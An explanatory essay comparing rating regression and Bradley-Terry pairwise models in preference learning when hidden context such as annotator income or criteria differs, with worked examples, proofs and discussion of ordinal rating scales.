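# Learning from ratings or from pairwise comparisons when context is hidden

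## What is hidden context, and what do the two methods learn from?

Preference learning uses people's judgements to estimate how good each option in a set is. People mostly either rate one option by itself, say from 1 to 5, or compare two options and pick the better one. The standard method for turning ratings into scores is least-squares regression. For comparisons, it is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If judgements depend on something missing from the data, such as who is judging, the two methods can rank the same options in opposite orders, and more data of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

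*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a company whose AI assistant advises high-school students on college admissions. The company trains the assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Users judge the assistant's answers, a reward model learns from those judgements to score answers, and further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers. An answer might include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less. Most users gain slightly from this, but poorer students, who need the information to see how they could afford college, lose a great deal.

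The original example suggests that 80% of users might have high incomes but gives no figures for the gains and losses, so those used here are invented. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each high-income student and +10 to each low-income student, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. If students report these values as ratings, the average for mentioning it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, and regression ranks mentioning it higher. If the same students only say which answer they prefer, mentioning it wins 20% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that win rate puts mentioning it below leaving it out by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points on the model's own scale. The rankings differ even though both fits are statistically correct and the students' preferences are the same in both surveys.

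### The formal set-up

An *option*, written $a$, $b$ or $c$, is something people judge, such as a policy, a product or a chatbot's answer. *Hidden context*, written $z$, is anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the learner. The students in the example know their family's income, but the dataset does not include it. Hidden context has a probability distribution, which in the example is 80% high income and 20% low.

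The *utility* $u(a,z)$ is a number for how good option $a$ is in context $z$. Averaging it over the distribution of hidden contexts gives the option's *expected utility*:

$$\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)].$$

A rating, in this set-up, is a direct report of $u(a,z)$. It carries *cardinal* information, meaning that it tells the learner how much better one option is than another. A *pairwise comparison* carries only *ordinal* information: which of the two is better. The *win rate* of $a$ against $b$ is the probability, over hidden contexts, that $a$ is the preferred option, with ties counting one half:

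$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + \tfrac12 \Pr_z[u(a,z) = u(b,z)].$$

An option's *Borda count* is its average win rate. The name comes from the voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, which scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter places below it. For a set of $n$ options, Siththaranjan and colleagues define it as

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where the sum includes $a$ itself, as a tie worth one half. That convention looks odd but is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every option. In the grant example, mentioning has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 and leaving out has 0.65.

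Here a person in a given context always picks the option with the higher utility, and chooses between tied options with equal probability. All the remaining randomness comes from $z$, which includes whatever would normally count as error. Textbook accounts of the Bradley-Terry model instead start from a single utility per option and add randomness to each choice through a *link function*, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred.

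*Rating regression* then fits one score per option by making the squared gap between score and rating as small as possible on average:

$$\hat u = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \big(v(a) - u(a,z)\big)^2\Big].$$

The *Bradley-Terry model* also has one score per option, and says that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(v(a)-v(b))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Fitting it means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. With every pair equally common in the data, that amounts to

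$$\hat u = \arg\min_{v}\; -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\Big[p(a,b)\log\sigma\big(v(a)-v(b)\big) + p(b,a)\log\sigma\big(v(b)-v(a)\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a v(a)^2.$$

The last term is a small penalty on large scores. Without it, an option that won every comparison would get an infinite score, and the overall level of the scores would be undetermined because the model uses only the differences between them. The gap of 1.39 in the grant example comes from fitting without the penalty; a positive $\lambda$ shrinks the gap but doesn't change the order. Both formulas describe an ideal case, with unlimited data and a score for each option that can vary independently. A real reward model is a neural network that scores many options with the same parameters, and it may not reach either ideal.

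### Four sources of hidden context

In the grant example, the hidden context is a fact about the judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that three other familiar problems have the same mathematical form, and that preference learning therefore almost always involves hidden context. The quality of the evidence varies considerably across the four problems.

Hidden context can be a fact that the annotator, the person who supplies ratings or comparisons, has and the learner lacks. If annotators' preferences shift with the day of the week and the dataset has no dates, the day is hidden context. A more common case is a question that leaves out something the answer depends on. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example of "Is coffee good for you?", where a positive answer about antioxidants doesn't help someone who should avoid coffee because of a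 health condition. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, and three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. Human evaluators who received invented background about the user agreed with each other more often, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Adding context could also change which of two models ranked higher. An evaluator without the background has to imagine a user, and that imagined user is part of $z$.

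**Mixed labelling criteria.** Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset consists of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the more harmless one in the other. Training a single reward model on the combined data without marking which part each comparison came from makes the criterion a hidden context. This can also happen when the instructions give only one criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same people again would not reveal this, since each may apply their own reading consistently.

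**Differences between annotators** are the source of hidden context with the most data behind them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets that had previously been released only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, and they diverged on about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the preferences implied by those scores diverged on 24%. Both figures leave out pairs where annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences. The datasets used different prompts and annotators, so the lower figure isn't evidence in favour of ratings. In the examples the researchers sorted by hand, the length of the answer played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and plain errors in the answers played a part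 in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from taste or from how people read the prompt.

People differ in their values as well as their tastes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among four answers to everyday chatbot prompts. In every country, substantial numbers leaned towards secular answers and substantial numbers towards traditional ones. The researchers had picked the answers to bring out these differences, so the study is stronger evidence that the differences exist than of how often ordinary answers would trigger them.

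**Noisy judgement.** People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but ratings show the same inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

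We can include noise by letting $z$ contain a random error for each option, so that $u(a,z) = \mu(a) + z(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is the person's settled view. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an established alternative to Bradley-Terry. The mathematics still works, but the interpretation may not, because it assumes that the person has a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange clearly different scores, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. Those cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the proportion among all ratings must be lower. But for judgements like the three greetings, there is no obvious reason to treat $u(a,z)$ as anyone's utility, and both methods will still average it in with the rest.

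### Where each kind of data is used

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that there is an old debate over whether people should judge items one at a time or side by side. Reward models are now mostly trained on comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on relative rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as metadata, and calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common type. Annotators may mark an answer as "much better" or "slightly better", but developers usually reduce this to a simple choice between answers before training. Some datasets start from ratings and convert them into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one, which discards how far apart the ratings were. Comparisons are also used outside training. Arena's *FAQ* explains that its public leaderboard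 of AI models is based on users' votes between answers, using a Bradley-Terry model.

Developers can also train a reward model on ratings, for example by squared error on the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* tested models of this kind alongside Bradley-Terry ones. Chat products collect cruder ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI added that data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update. These ratings are absolute judgements, since each concerns a single answer, but they are a poor measure of $u(a,z)$. If students in the grant example gave a thumbs-up to any answer worth more than 0 to them, 20% would approve of mentioning the grant, and the ratings would not show the +10, just as the comparisons don't.

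### What the two methods converge to

In the ideal case described above, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove one result for each method. For rating regression, the fitted score of every option equals its expected utility:

$$\hat u(a) = \bar u(a) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

For the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores put the options in the order of their Borda counts:

$$\hat u(a) > \hat u(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b).$$

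The second result is weaker because it determines only the order of the scores. It is also much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity behind it to Zermelo, with several independent rediscoveries since. The early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true of the data, but the version relevant here does not.

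With only two options, the Borda count picks the majority's favourite, so adding a third option makes the example more informative. Suppose the assistant could also include a one-line link about the grant, worth −0.5 to high-income students and +6 to low-income ones (these numbers are also invented).

| Option | High income (80%) | Low income (20%) | Expected utility | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
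|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the grant | −1 | +10 | 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
| One-line link | −0.5 | +6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.97 |

The two methods now produce opposite rankings. The comparisons also do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving the grant out beats the link 80% of the time, and the link beats the full explanation 80% of the time. If the model were true, each of those win rates would correspond to a score gap of 1.39, the gap between the two extremes would be twice that, and leaving the grant out would beat the full explanation 94% of the time. The real figure is 80% again, because the same high-income students decide all three contests. No set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fitted scores imply about 72.5% between neighbours, which is too low, and 87.5% between the extremes, which is too high. These errors cancel for the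 option of leaving the grant out, whose predicted win rates average 80%, the same as in the data. The averages also match for the other two options, and the proof for comparisons depends on this match.

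## What does regression on ratings converge to?

The proof for ratings is shorter than the one for comparisons because it can take one option at a time. Pick an option $a$, and write $U$ for its rating $u(a,z)$, which varies only because the hidden context $z$ varies. Let $v$ be the score that the model gives to $a$, and $\bar u$ the option's expected utility. Adding and subtracting $\bar u$ inside the squared error gives

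$$(v-U)^2 = (v-\bar u)^2 + 2(v-\bar u)(\bar u-U) + (\bar u-U)^2.$$

Now average over $z$. The middle term disappears, because $\bar u-U$ averages to zero, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_z[(v-U)^2] = (v-\bar u)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_z(U).$$

The variance does not involve $v$, so no choice of score can reduce it. The other term is zero when $v=\bar u$ and positive everywhere else, so the expected utility is the best score. Each option's score appears in only one term of the full objective, so the same argument applies to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues reach the result by multiplying out the square, but splitting the error into two terms also shows that the disagreement remains as variance.

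In the grant example, explaining the grant has an expected utility of 1.2, with a variance of 19.36. A score of 1.2 leaves an average squared error of 19.36, and a score of 0 is only slightly worse, at 20.8. These errors come from the disagreement between high-income and low-income students, so more data or a bigger network would not reduce them, though a developer might suspect the training. The fitted score does not show this disagreement, since an answer that every student rated at 1.2 would get the same score.

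The proof assumes a model that can give each option any score. A less flexible model still can't reduce the variance, so regression picks the scores closest to the expected utilities in squared distance, among those the model can produce. These scores may rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose three answers of length 1, 2 and 3 have expected utilities of 0, 3 and 2, and the model can only fit a straight line through length. The best line gives them 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67, so the longest answer ranks first even though the middle one is better. How often people rate each answer also affects the result, because the line fits best where there are most ratings. With a fully flexible model and unlimited data, the rating frequency has no effect.

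Regression also needs a lot of data to estimate the average reliably when it depends on a few people with strong views. With a flexible model and no penalty on the scores, the fitted score is the average of the ratings in the sample. If ten randomly chosen students rate the explanation of the grant, there is an 11% chance that none of them has a low income. The score is then −1, and regression ranks the explanation below leaving the grant out.

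### The choice of loss function

A loss function penalizes the gap between a score and a rating, and squared error is only one option. With absolute error, the penalty is the size of the gap. Raising the score slightly reduces the penalty for each rating above it and increases the penalty for each rating below it by the same amount. The total penalty stops falling when as many ratings are above the score as below it, so the score with the lowest total penalty is the median.

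For a chosen $\tau$ between 0 and 1, quantile loss multiplies the gap between the score and the rating by $\tau$ when the score is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. The score that minimizes the average loss is the $\tau$-quantile, which has a share $\tau$ of the ratings below it. Setting $\tau=0.5$ gives the median again.

Developers who worry about outliers often use Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors beyond a threshold. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats means and medians as limiting cases of what this family of losses estimates. The scores in the grant example, with the ratings unchanged, are as follows.

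| Loss | Explain the grant | One-line link | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Absolute error | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

Absolute error gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model, even though it uses the full ratings. Absolute error ranks by the median and Bradley-Terry by the Borda count. These can disagree, but here more than half the population shares the same view, and that group decides both. Huber loss also puts the explanation last, because it limits the influence of outliers, which here are the low-income students' ratings.

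*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) works out the general theory for forecasting. The same mathematics applies here because a forecaster who must name one number for an uncertain quantity has the same problem as a model that must give an option one score. Apart from technical conditions, the losses that give the mean are exactly those of the form $\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$, where $x$ is the forecast, $y$ is the outcome and $\phi$ is a convex function. Squared error has this form, and so does cross-entropy, up to a term that doesn't depend on the score. A developer who rescales ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trains with cross-entropy therefore still gets the mean.

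Gneiting also shows that a mismatched loss can favor an uninformed forecast over the true mean. In a simulation of a volatile asset, one forecaster knew the true mean for each day and another predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). The asset's value was usually small and occasionally very large, so a low constant was close to the median and far from the mean.

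Reward models trained on absolute scores usually use squared error, according to Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024). Dorka replaced it with quantile loss at a series of evenly spaced values of $\tau$, so that the model estimates a whole distribution of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while ArmoRM, which uses squared error and the same base model, scored 90.8. A small gap is unsurprising, because when Dorka's model has to produce a single reward, it takes the mean of its estimated distribution, which is roughly what squared error estimates. The distribution is more useful to a developer who wants something other than the mean. Dorka used it to penalise answers that some people might rate very low, and the resulting chatbot gave fewer extremely bad answers.

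### Who rates what

The proof also assumes that the people who rate an option are a fair sample of the hidden contexts. Let $\pi_a(z)$ be the probability that someone in context $z$ rates option $a$. Regression on the ratings that actually arrive converges to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_z[\pi_a(z)\,u(a,z)]}{\mathbb{E}_z[\pi_a(z)]} = \bar u(a) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_z\big(\pi_a(z),\,u(a,z)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_z[\pi_a(z)]}.$$

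Regression on ratings converges to an option's mean rating among the people who rated it. This mean equals the expected utility if the chance of rating an option is unrelated to how much someone likes it. If high-income students instead rate 10% of the answers they see and low-income students only 3%, the score for explaining the grant falls from 1.2 to −0.23, below the score of 0 for leaving it out.

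In that case every score describes the same group, even if it is the wrong one, but when people choose which options to rate, each score describes a different group. This happens with film ratings, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch. In the comments under *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post comparing ways to analyse star ratings, the post's author warns that reviewers select themselves separately for each film, which makes the results very hard to interpret. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products have the same weakness, because users decide when to press them.

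Selection can reverse a ranking even if all annotators prefer the same option. Suppose a strict annotator rates $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 3, and a lenient annotator rates them at 4 and 5. Both prefer $b$ by one point. If each annotator supplies half the ratings for each option, the means are 3 and 4, and regression correctly ranks $b$ first. If the lenient annotator supplies 90% of the ratings for $a$ and 10% of those for $b$, the means are 3.8 and 3.2, and regression ranks $a$ first. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this mistake, because both annotators would always choose $b$.

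Leniency of this kind adds a constant to all of a person's ratings. If every annotator rates every option, the average constant is the same for each option and doesn't affect the ranking. If the developer instead assigns options to annotators at random, this holds only on average, so leniency still adds noise in a small dataset. When the data are unbalanced but the developer knows who gave each rating, they can fit a separate constant for each annotator alongside the option scores. This recovers the one-point gap in the example because both annotators rated both options. It would fail if the lenient annotator had rated only $a$ and the strict one only $b$.

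### A rating is not a utility

Up to here a rating has been a direct report of $u(a,z)$. On a real scale, a person has to convert how good an option is into one of a few permitted answers. The rating is then $g_z(u(a,z))$, where $g_z$ is a function that never decreases, has a top and a bottom, and may differ from person to person. The proof applies to whatever numbers are in the dataset, so regression converges to the mean rating,

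$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

which can rank the options differently from expected utility.

A limited rating scale can be enough to cause this. Suppose students rate the assistant's answers from 1 to 5, where 3 means the answer makes no difference to them and each point is worth one unit of utility. High-income students rate the explanation of the grant at 2. Low-income students would need to rate it at 13, but the highest rating they can give is 5. The mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, which is below the 3 for leaving the grant out. Rating regression gets the right answer in the original example only because the scale there has no limit.

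The ranking also depends on the spacing between categories. Suppose everyone rates option $a$ at 4, while 60% of people rate option $b$ at 5 and the other 40% rate it at 2. The means are 4 for $a$ and 3.8 for $b$. But the labels 1 to 5 only give the order of the categories, and people might save the top rating for answers they find exceptional. If a 5 is really worth 6, with the other categories unchanged, the mean for $b$ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, and $b$ ranks first. More generally, $b$ ranks first whenever the step from 4 to 5 is more than two-thirds of the distance from 2 to 4. With equal spacing, that step is half the distance.

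Some rankings survive any relabelling that keeps the categories in order. To see which, write the difference between two mean ratings as a sum over the steps of the scale:

$$\bar r(a)-\bar r(b) = \sum_k \Delta_k\big[\Pr(r_a>k)-\Pr(r_b>k)\big],$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the ratings of the two options and $\Delta_k$ is the size of the step from category $k$ to the next. If no bracket is negative, no choice of positive step sizes can put $b$ ahead. In the example, the brackets for the steps above 2 and 3 are both +0.4, and the bracket for the step above 4 is −0.6, so the ranking depends on the spacing. This will be common when hidden context matters, because an option that divides people tends to have more ratings at both ends.

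Medians don't have this problem if everyone uses the same scale. The median rating is 4 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, and $b$ stays ahead whatever values we assign to the categories, as long as higher categories get higher values. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels, which is the information ratings were supposed to add.

The two kinds of data would be equivalent if each person rated an option by the share of the other options it beats, counting ties as half. An option's average rating would then be its average win rate, so regression would rank options by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the underlying identity, that an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. People who grade on a curve, giving their top marks to whatever is best in the batch, partly rate this way.

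### The dispute over averaging ordinal scales

Researchers in psychology and economics have argued about this problem for decades, mostly over surveys in which people rate their agreement, health or happiness. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for these ordered response scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce false positives, hide real effects and reverse the order of two means, and that averaging several ratings doesn't prevent these errors.

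They recommend the ordered probit model. It assumes that opinions about each option follow a normal distribution on a continuous scale, and that a person's rating goes up by one for each threshold their opinion exceeds. The model estimates the mean and spread of those opinions from the ratings. For example, suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and an option gets the top rating from 60% of people and the bottom rating from 20%. Only a very wide distribution fits both figures, and its mean is about 5.8, above the top of the scale, although the mean rating is about 3.8. If another option has a mean rating of 4.2 and little disagreement, its underlying mean is also about 4.2. The divisive option therefore ranks lower by average rating but higher by ordered probit. *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* shows a similar reversal in the star ratings of two real films.

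Ordered probit fitted the film ratings much better, but a good fit doesn't settle which film people like more. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that ordered probit can't settle it either unless the two distributions have exactly the same variance. Suppose the model finds that group 1 has a higher mean than group 2, $\mu_1>\mu_2$, but a smaller variance, $\sigma_1^2<\sigma_2^2$. Nothing in the data says that the continuous scale $x$ is the right one. If true happiness is $e^{cx}$ for some positive $c$, everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answers, but the mean of each group becomes $e^{c\mu+c^2\sigma^2/2}$. Group 2 is then happier on average whenever

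$$c > \frac{2(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}.$$

If group 1 has the larger variance, $-e^{-cx}$ reverses the ranking in the same way. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that different groups turn happiness into answers in the same way. The reversal argument applies directly to options whose ratings differ in spread.

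One reply is that people seem to use these scales in a regular way, even if the theory allows them not to. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used long-running surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to check whether people's satisfaction ratings predicted what they did the following year. The less satisfied people were with a home, job or partner, the more likely they were to leave, and the less satisfied they were with their health, the more likely they were to go to hospital. In 9 of 12 cases, a single rating predicted the action better than a set of variables including income, employment and marital status, though often by a small margin. The relationship between rating and action was also roughly linear.

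This is good evidence that ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that they are equally spaced, because it shows only the combined effect of two steps, from feeling to rating and from feeling to action. A straight line could mean that both steps are linear, or that they are curved in the same way. Each extra unit of unhappiness might well raise the chance of quitting by more than the last.

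Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the spacing more directly. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to position the points of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale along a line, so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. Their measure of unequal spacing is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 for equal spacing and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on which respondents they included and how they adjusted the answers. Three other methods mostly gave somewhat lower figures. About 36% of respondents who passed the checks said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5.

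On the same measure, the relabelling in the example above, where a 5 is worth 6, scores 0.20. The mildest relabelling that ties $a$ and $b$ scores only 0.07. So departures of the size that Kaiser and Lepinteur found could reverse the ranking of $a$ and $b$, at least if five-point ratings of options resemble life-satisfaction scores. The averages may overstate this risk, though. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people's uneven gaps fall in different places, with little pattern. If the way people use the scale is also unrelated to which option they prefer, much of this unevenness cancels out in a mean over many people.

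Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the regressions from 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimated effects. Some relabelling of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of these effects, but only about 25% could be reversed by a relabelling as mild as those people seem to use. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed by such a mild relabelling. Bond and Lang are therefore right about what ordinal data can prove, but many of the rankings they question would reverse only if people used the scale very strangely. Rankings of options with nearly equal mean ratings and very different spreads are still at risk of reversal.

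The relative sizes of effects were much less stable than their signs. This matters for reward models because the gap between two scores affects how hard training pushes a system towards the better answer. Even if mean ratings put the answers in the right order, training on them can push too hard in some places and not enough in others.

### When people use the scale differently

Equal spacing would not help if one person's 70 means the same as another person's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, studied this with calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 3,358 online respondents, those who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give higher numbers for their own wellbeing, and those who spread their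 calibration answers more widely tended to spread their wellbeing answers more widely too. Both habits varied with demographic group.

Two numbers per person described most of the differences: a shift $d_z$, which moves all of someone's ratings up or down, and a stretch $s_z$, which sets how much of the scale they use. If a rating is $d_z+s_z\,u(a,z)$, the mean rating in a balanced design is

$$\mathbb{E}_z[d_z]+\mathbb{E}_z[s_z]\,\bar u(a)+\mathrm{Cov}_z\big(s_z,u(a,z)\big).$$

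The first term is the same for every option, and multiplying all the expected utilities by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Only the covariance can change the ranking, and it does so when the people who like an option use more or less of the scale than the people who dislike it. If low-income students in the grant example used 30% as much of the scale as high-income students, they would report their +10 as +3. The mean rating for explaining the grant would then be −0.2, and leaving it out would rank first.

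A constant for each annotator removes the shift but not the stretch. A common remedy for both is to standardise, by subtracting each person's mean rating and dividing by their standard deviation. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, this mixes up how people use the scale with how they feel. In the grant example, high-income students care little about any of the three options and low-income students care a great deal, but after standardising, both groups' ratings have the same spread. The mean scores become −0.75 for explaining the grant, 0.03 for the link and 0.72 for leaving it out. This order matches the Bradley-Terry model's, because standardising has removed the difference in intensity that made the two methods disagree.

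Another approach is to have people rate short descriptions of imaginary lives and use their answers to put everyone on a common scale. But respondents may fill in missing details from their own circumstances, so they may not all be rating the same life. Rating the darkness of a circle leaves less room for this, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. The rest is specific to the question's topic, so ratings of circles can't correct for it.

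The corrections barely changed how life satisfaction related to demographic characteristics, but they changed several of the results for anxiety. With only a few calibration questions per person, corrected scores for individuals were biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected averages and other summary statistics directly. That would suit rating regression, which needs only the mean for each option.

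Annotators of chatbot answers could also take calibration questions, but good ones would be hard to write. Two people looking at the same circle are judging the same shade of grey, but if two annotators rate the same chatbot answer 3 and 5, they may be using the scale differently or they may disagree about the answer, and the ratings alone don't show which.

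## Why does a Bradley-Terry model rank options by Borda count?

The proof for ratings doesn't apply to comparisons. Regression on ratings can find each option's score separately, but every comparison involves two scores, so changing one option's score affects the fit to every comparison that includes that option. The proof for comparisons is therefore based on how the total loss changes when one score changes and the others stay fixed.

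### The derivation

Start with a single pair. Let $d = v(a)-v(b)$ be the gap between the two scores and $p$ the observed win rate of $a$ against $b$. The expected logistic loss on this pair is

$$\ell(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so

$$\ell'(d) = -p\,(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between two options' scores is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. If the model predicts 60% and the observed rate is 80%, the slope is −0.2, so widening the gap reduces the loss.

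The full loss is the average over all pairs, and $v(a)$ appears in the $n-1$ pairs that include $a$. Without the penalty on large scores, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v(a)} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{b\neq a}\big[\sigma(v(a)-v(b)) - p(a,b)\big].$$

At the minimum, this is zero for every option $a$, so the predicted win rates of $a$ add up to the same total as its observed ones. The model's errors in the grant example therefore cancel for each option.

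Now include the comparison of $a$ with itself. It adds $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to the predicted total and a tie worth $\tfrac12$ to the observed total. Dividing both by $n$ gives

$$BC(a) = F(\hat u(a)), \qquad F(t) = \frac1n\sum_b \sigma\big(t-\hat u(b)\big).$$

Counting each option against itself makes $F$ the same function for every option. Without this convention, the sum for $a$ would leave out $a$ and the sum for $b$ would leave out $b$. Every term of $F$ increases with $t$, so $F$ does too, and the option with the higher score must have the higher Borda count.

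Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover the penalized loss, for which the condition becomes

$$BC(a) = F(\hat u(a)) + \frac{\lambda(n-1)}{2}\,\hat u(a).$$

The penalty pulls the scores towards zero, so the predicted and observed averages no longer match. But the right-hand side still rises with the score, so the order is unchanged.

The theorem does not make the scores proportional to Borda counts. $F$ flattens towards both ends, which stretches the score differences among options that nearly always win and among those that nearly always lose. With two options and no penalty, raising a win rate from 50% to 59% widens the score gap by 0.36, while raising it from 90% to 99% widens it by 2.4. A large gap therefore means that nearly everyone agrees on which option is better, though they may all care very little.

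### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited data only so that the observed win rates equal the true ones. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the same derivation applies to a finite sample, and the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the sample's Borda counts. Borda counts can be more stable than average ratings. Suppose ten randomly chosen students compare all three options in the grant example. Explaining the grant ranks above leaving it out only if at least six of the ten have low incomes, which has a probability of about 0.6%. With ratings from ten students, the chance of reversing the large-sample ranking was 11%.

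The loss must also have a minimum at finite scores. Without a penalty, it has none if the options can be split into two groups so that no option in one group ever beats an option in the other. A single unanimous pair does not cause this if other comparisons link the two options in the opposite direction. Any positive penalty ensures that a finite minimum exists.

The derivation also needs a free score for each option, since it moves one score while holding the rest fixed. Finally, every option has to face the same mix of opponents. If $w(a,b)$ is how often annotators compare $a$ with $b$, the general condition at the minimum is

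$$\sum_{b\neq a} w(a,b)\,\sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)) = \sum_{b\neq a} w(a,b)\,p(a,b).$$

If a developer draws both options in each pair independently from one distribution $q$, then $w(a,b)$ is proportional to $q(a)q(b)$. The factor $q(a)$ cancels, and the scores rank options by a Borda count that gives more weight to opponents drawn more often. With other designs, an option that mostly faces weak opponents can have a higher average win rate than another option but a lower score, so the ranking depends on which options people compare.

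### From tournaments to hidden context

The identity comes from work on tournaments. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in the 1920s to estimate what he called "playing strengths", as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A strength is $\pi_a = e^{v(a)}$, and $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\pi_a/(\pi_a+\pi_b)$. If $a$ wins $W_a$ games in total and plays $N_{ab}$ games against $b$, matching predicted wins to actual wins and rearranging gives

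$$\pi_a = \frac{W_a}{\sum_{b\neq a} N_{ab}/(\pi_a+\pi_b)}.$$

Zermelo's algorithm starts from a guess at the strengths and repeatedly evaluates the right-hand side until they stop changing. Statisticians relied on it for decades, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), although it can be slow and Newman's variant is usually faster.

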